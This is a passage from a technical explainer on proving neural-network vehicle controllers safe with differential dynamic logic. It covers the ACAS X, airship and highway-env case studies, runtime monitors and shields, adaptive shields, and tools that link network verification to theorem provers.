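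The second system gives pilots advice about avoiding collisions. It consists of networks with 270 neurons each, which other researchers had trained to imitate a version of ACAS X. Teuber and colleagues reused the safe envelope from Jeannin's dL proof and considered another aircraft in level flight. The result depends on the previous piece of advice:

| Previous advice | Result | Time | Counterexample regions |
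|---|---|---|---|
| do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none |
| do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none |
| descend or climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.2 to 5.5 h | 34,658 to 49,428 |
| stronger descent or climb | unsafe | 3.7 to 4.9 h | 5,259 to 11,323 |

In one counterexample, the network advises the pilot to climb and then reverses its advice, leading to a near collision six seconds later. The two "safe" results are narrow. They exclude the message that no conflict exists, and the researchers found counterexamples there too when the other aircraft was climbing or descending.

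The third system is the airship in the wind. The researchers translated its safety claim from a differential game into dL and proved the dL claim. They then trained a network in random turbulence. NCubeV found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space, although the network had flown 30,000 time steps without a crash and the researchers had expected verification to go well. These actions lead to crashes only under particular sequences of gusts, which random turbulence almost never produces but Demon would choose.

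### The highway study

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer tried all of this on a challenge from the ABZ 2025 conference, in which a network must drive a car on a highway without hitting neighbouring cars. The conference organisers supplied a written specification and a simulator called highway-env.

The dL model has two cars in a single lane. The other car may pick any acceleration within its physical limits, at any moment. The network's car reacts at least once every T seconds, and its brakes may not always deliver full power. Let b be the braking that it can rely on, B the strongest braking that any car can achieve, and L the length of a car. With e for the network's car and o for the one in front, the braking condition is

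`xₑ + L ≤ xₒ ∧ xₑ + vₑ²/2b + L < xₒ + vₒ²/2B`

The cars must be at least a car's length apart now and still be that far apart after both brake to a stop, even if the front car brakes as hard as possible. Any action other than braking must also allow for the time until the next decision. Driving at constant speed adds Tvₑ to the left side of the second inequality, and accelerating at rate A adds (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + Tvₑ).

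Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with b = 5, B = 8, A = 5, L = 5 and T = 1. The network's car needs 90 metres to stop and the front car needs 56.25. The distance between the cars' positions must therefore be more than 38.75 metres for the situation to be controllable. Holding the speed requires more than 68.75 metres, and accelerating requires more than 103.75.

Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that a car obeying these rules never collides, however long the trip. They also proved the mirror-image case, in which the other car approaches from behind. The network study used only the first case. The network scores three actions (brake, hold speed and accelerate), and the car takes the one with the highest score.

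The first network had no crashes in 1,000 simulated trips. NCubeV then found 14,917 regions in which the network violated the monitor's conditions. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes, all of which braking would have prevented.

The researchers blamed the network's training. In highway-env, an algorithm designed to study traffic jams drives the other cars, and they hardly ever brake hard, so training never required the network to allow for hard braking. When the front car made an emergency stop and the network's car had only its guaranteed braking power, the network's car crashed in 99.6% of trips.

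The second network trained under harsher conditions. In each round, each of the other cars had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop, and 80% of the trips started in a state where the invariant held. The network was also much smaller, since verification time can grow exponentially with size. It had no crashes in 1,000 trips even when the front car braked hard, but like the first network, it failed verification.

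| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2 layers of 256 | 2 layers of 16 |
| Cars in the verified specification | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Braking power | guaranteed power may be below the maximum | always 5 m/s² |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found in default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found with the front car braking | 3,593 | 8,713 |

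The last two rows count crashes in simulations deliberately started from places where the verifier had found a mistake, so they are not crash rates. The two networks also had to meet different specifications, so the second network's larger numbers do not mean that it drives worse. The counts do show that both networks make avoidable mistakes that 1,000 ordinary trips had not revealed.

### How the shield performed

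Since neither network passed, the researchers tested two ways of using the first one safely. A monitor in the style of VeriPhy replaces each rejected action with braking. A shield in the style of justified speculative control picks the action with the highest score among those that the monitor accepts. All 1,000 trips in each test started in states where the invariant holds, and Prebet and colleagues report these results:

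| Traffic | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| default: reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| default: crashes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| front car brakes: reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |
| front car brakes: crashes | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

In default traffic, the shield did not reduce reward, while the monitor reduced it by about 5%. The shield can hold the car's speed when accelerating would be unsafe. It did so in 6.3% of time steps, whereas the monitored car never held its speed.

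The shield normally filters actions only while the motion fits the model, but highway-env departed from the model so often that the shield would have been off most of the time. The researchers therefore loosened it to check only whether the current state satisfied the invariant, and relaxed the speed limits in that check because the simulator sometimes exceeded them. The safety theorem assumes that the motion fits the model, so the zeros in the table are experimental results that the theorem alone does not imply.

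### A simulator that broke its own specification

Highway-env departed from the written specification in several other ways. The most basic concerned the actions. In the specification, "brake" slows the car down, but in the organisers' configuration it lowers a target speed by one step. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 therefore speeds up when the network brakes, because the new target is 15. No proof about braking applies to such a car, so the researchers changed the configuration and trained their own networks.

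The simulator also always gave the car full braking power, although the specification allows less, and it seems to have started trips from only a small part of the permitted states. It also computed motion in coarse time steps. For the second network, 181 of the crashes in default traffic and 40 of those with a braking front car happened even if the car braked as hard as it could, which the dL proof rules out. With finer time steps, full braking prevented all of these crashes, but the network still crashed in almost all of the cases when it drove itself.

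Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers. They admit that the fault could have been in the model instead. They trusted the model because a written specification supported it, but many projects have no such specification.

### Shields that loosen as they learn

A fixed shield must assume the worst about everything the engineer doesn't know. If a vehicle's brakes might be weak, it must always drive as if they were. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a finite set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof. The learner may take only actions that are safe under all the remaining models. It drops any model that the observed motion contradicts, and one version of the algorithm chooses actions to help rule models out. If the brakes provide either 4 or 5 metres per second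 squared, a vehicle at 20 metres per second must at first allow 50 metres to stop. Once its motion rules out the weaker brakes, it can allow 40. The guarantee depends on the true model being among the candidates.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, replace the list of candidates with unknown numbers and functions. In one of their examples, a train that receives the command u actually accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The shield works with a lower bound θ₁ on θ and an upper bound φ₂ on φ, and relies only on a braking power of

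`θ₁B − φ₂`

A single dL proof covers all values of the bounds, so the shield needs no new proof when they change. The proof also requires that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. If B is 5, θ₁ is 0.8 and φ₂ is 0.5, the train's guaranteed braking is 3.5 metres per second squared, and it needs 57 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.95 and 0.1, the stopping distance falls to 43 metres.

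The unknown can also vary from place to place, like the slope of a track. Let f(x) be the acceleration that the slope adds at position x. Feng and colleagues assume that f never exceeds a known limit F and changes by at most k per metre. An upper bound y on f at the train's current position therefore grows at rate kv when the train moves at speed v, until a new measurement tightens it. The shield first computes a rough stopping distance from F, then works out how large f could become within that distance and uses the result to compute a tighter one. With braking deceleration B = 5, F = 1, k = 0.005 and y = 0.2, the rough stopping distance for a train at 20 metres per second is 50 metres. The slope can add at most 0.2 + 50 × 0.005 = 0.45 over that distance, so 44 metres are enough.

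The measurements are noisy, and this is where probability enters. Feng and colleagues assume that the errors follow a normal distribution with a known spread σ. One reading ω at position z then gives

`f(x) ≤ ω + k|x − z| + error`

and averaging several such inequalities averages out the errors. If σ is 0.4, a bound from one reading needs an allowance of 1.9 to be wrong no more than once in a million times. With 16 independent readings, about 0.48 is enough.

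Every such bound carries a small risk, and the risks add up over a journey. The controller must keep the total below a limit, so it has to decide which readings to combine and when the result is worth the risk. Engineers write these shields in a language that permits only inference steps they have proved sound. The language leaves open which of those steps to use, so a learner can make that choice too.

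Feng and colleagues demonstrated the framework in four case studies, some with kinds of uncertainty that earlier shields could not express. The guarantee is probabilistic and depends on the assumptions about the noise and on the limits F and k. It would also fail if a quantity that the model treats as constant changed during the journey.

### Where the second player comes in

The proofs about networks in this section need only dL, not dGL, because a trained network leaves Angel no choices and a shield's proof covers every action the envelope permits.

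The second player matters earlier, in finding the control envelope. Teuber and colleagues name CESAR, which derives control envelopes from a game, as one source of envelopes for VerSAILLE. The airship's control envelope also came from a game.

Uppaal Coshy, a tool that Asger Horn Brorholt and colleagues presented in 2025, makes a shield by solving a game. It divides the state space into a grid of cells, which serve as positions in a finite game. The controller picks an action, and the environment picks the next cell from those the system could reach. The tool removes losing cells until none remain, as in the example of the overflowing tank, and compresses the result into a decision tree.

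This method is fully automatic and requires no invariant. But it is hard to compute exactly which cells a hybrid system can reach, so the tool estimates them by simulating from sample points in each cell. If the samples miss a dangerous move, the shield may permit an unsafe action. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of variables. A dL envelope takes more human effort, but it is a formula that holds for every state and every parameter value.

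### Joining the two proofs

VerSAILLE uses KeYmaera X to prove the envelope and a separate program, NCubeV, to check the network. Daggitt and colleagues point out that a pen-and-paper argument connects the two, and no computer checks that a formula has the same meaning in both programs. For example, the highway network receives positions and speeds on a rescaled range. If an engineer got the scale wrong in one place, the car could crash even though both proofs were correct.

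The Vehicle system lets an engineer write the network's specification once, then translates it for the network verifier and for a general theorem prover (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL or Imandra).

Their running example is a car in a crosswind. In each time step, the wind changes by at most 1, the car moves, and a sensor reports its position with an error of at most 0.25. The network sees the new reading s and the previous reading r, and changes the car's sideways velocity by g(s, r). The network verifier has to establish

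`|s| ≤ 3.25 ∧ |r| ≤ 3.25 → |g(s, r) + 2s − r| < 1.25`

The theorem prover then derives safety from this condition without using the network's internals. Let p be the car's position, v its velocity and w the wind. A suitable invariant is |p + v + w| < 2 and |p| < 3. The next position differs from p + v + w only by the change in the wind, so it stays within 3 of the centre line. The new value of p + v + w equals g(s, r) + 2s − r plus sensor errors totalling at most 0.75. Its absolute value is therefore below 1.25 + 0.75 = 2, and the invariant holds again.

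Daggitt and colleagues proved this example in all four provers. In Rocq, they also proved unlimited safety for a medical device with continuous dynamics and a neural controller. They believe this is the first such result in a general-purpose prover.

### Choosing a route

| Route | Work before use | Work at each decision | Network size | If the network chooses badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| monitor | envelope proof | check one action | no limit | a fallback takes over |
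| shield | envelope proof | check each available action | no limit | the best permitted action replaces it |
| adaptive shield | proof for all values of the bounds | the same, plus statistics | no limit | a permitted action replaces it |
| network verification | envelope proof, then minutes or hours per network | none | hundreds of neurons | the engineer learns of it before use |

Shields and monitors take little work because they don't analyze the network's internals, so an engineer can retrain the network or swap it for a larger one without a new proof. However, the car has to run the checking software and needs a safe action in every state. A shield also works best with a short list of actions, such as the three on the highway. If the network outputs an exact acceleration instead, the shield has no ranked alternatives to choose from when it rejects that value.

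A verified network's actions do not need to be checked on the road, so this approach suits systems with no obvious fallback. It also avoids unnecessary interventions. But the network must be verified again after every retraining, and it must be small. The largest in these studies is the first highway network, with 512 neurons. Teuber presented VerSAILLE in the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, an online series about AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, under the title *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2026), but the results concern small controllers for vehicles.

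The larger obstacle is that few networks pass verification. Both highway networks failed, as did most of the aircraft networks. Teuber and colleagues say the bottleneck for further case studies is the shortage of networks that are safe for unlimited time. A failed verification is still useful, because NCubeV lists every region where the network can act unsafely. The engineer can train the network further in those regions, as in the cruise-control example, or switch to a fallback there and use the network alone everywhere else.
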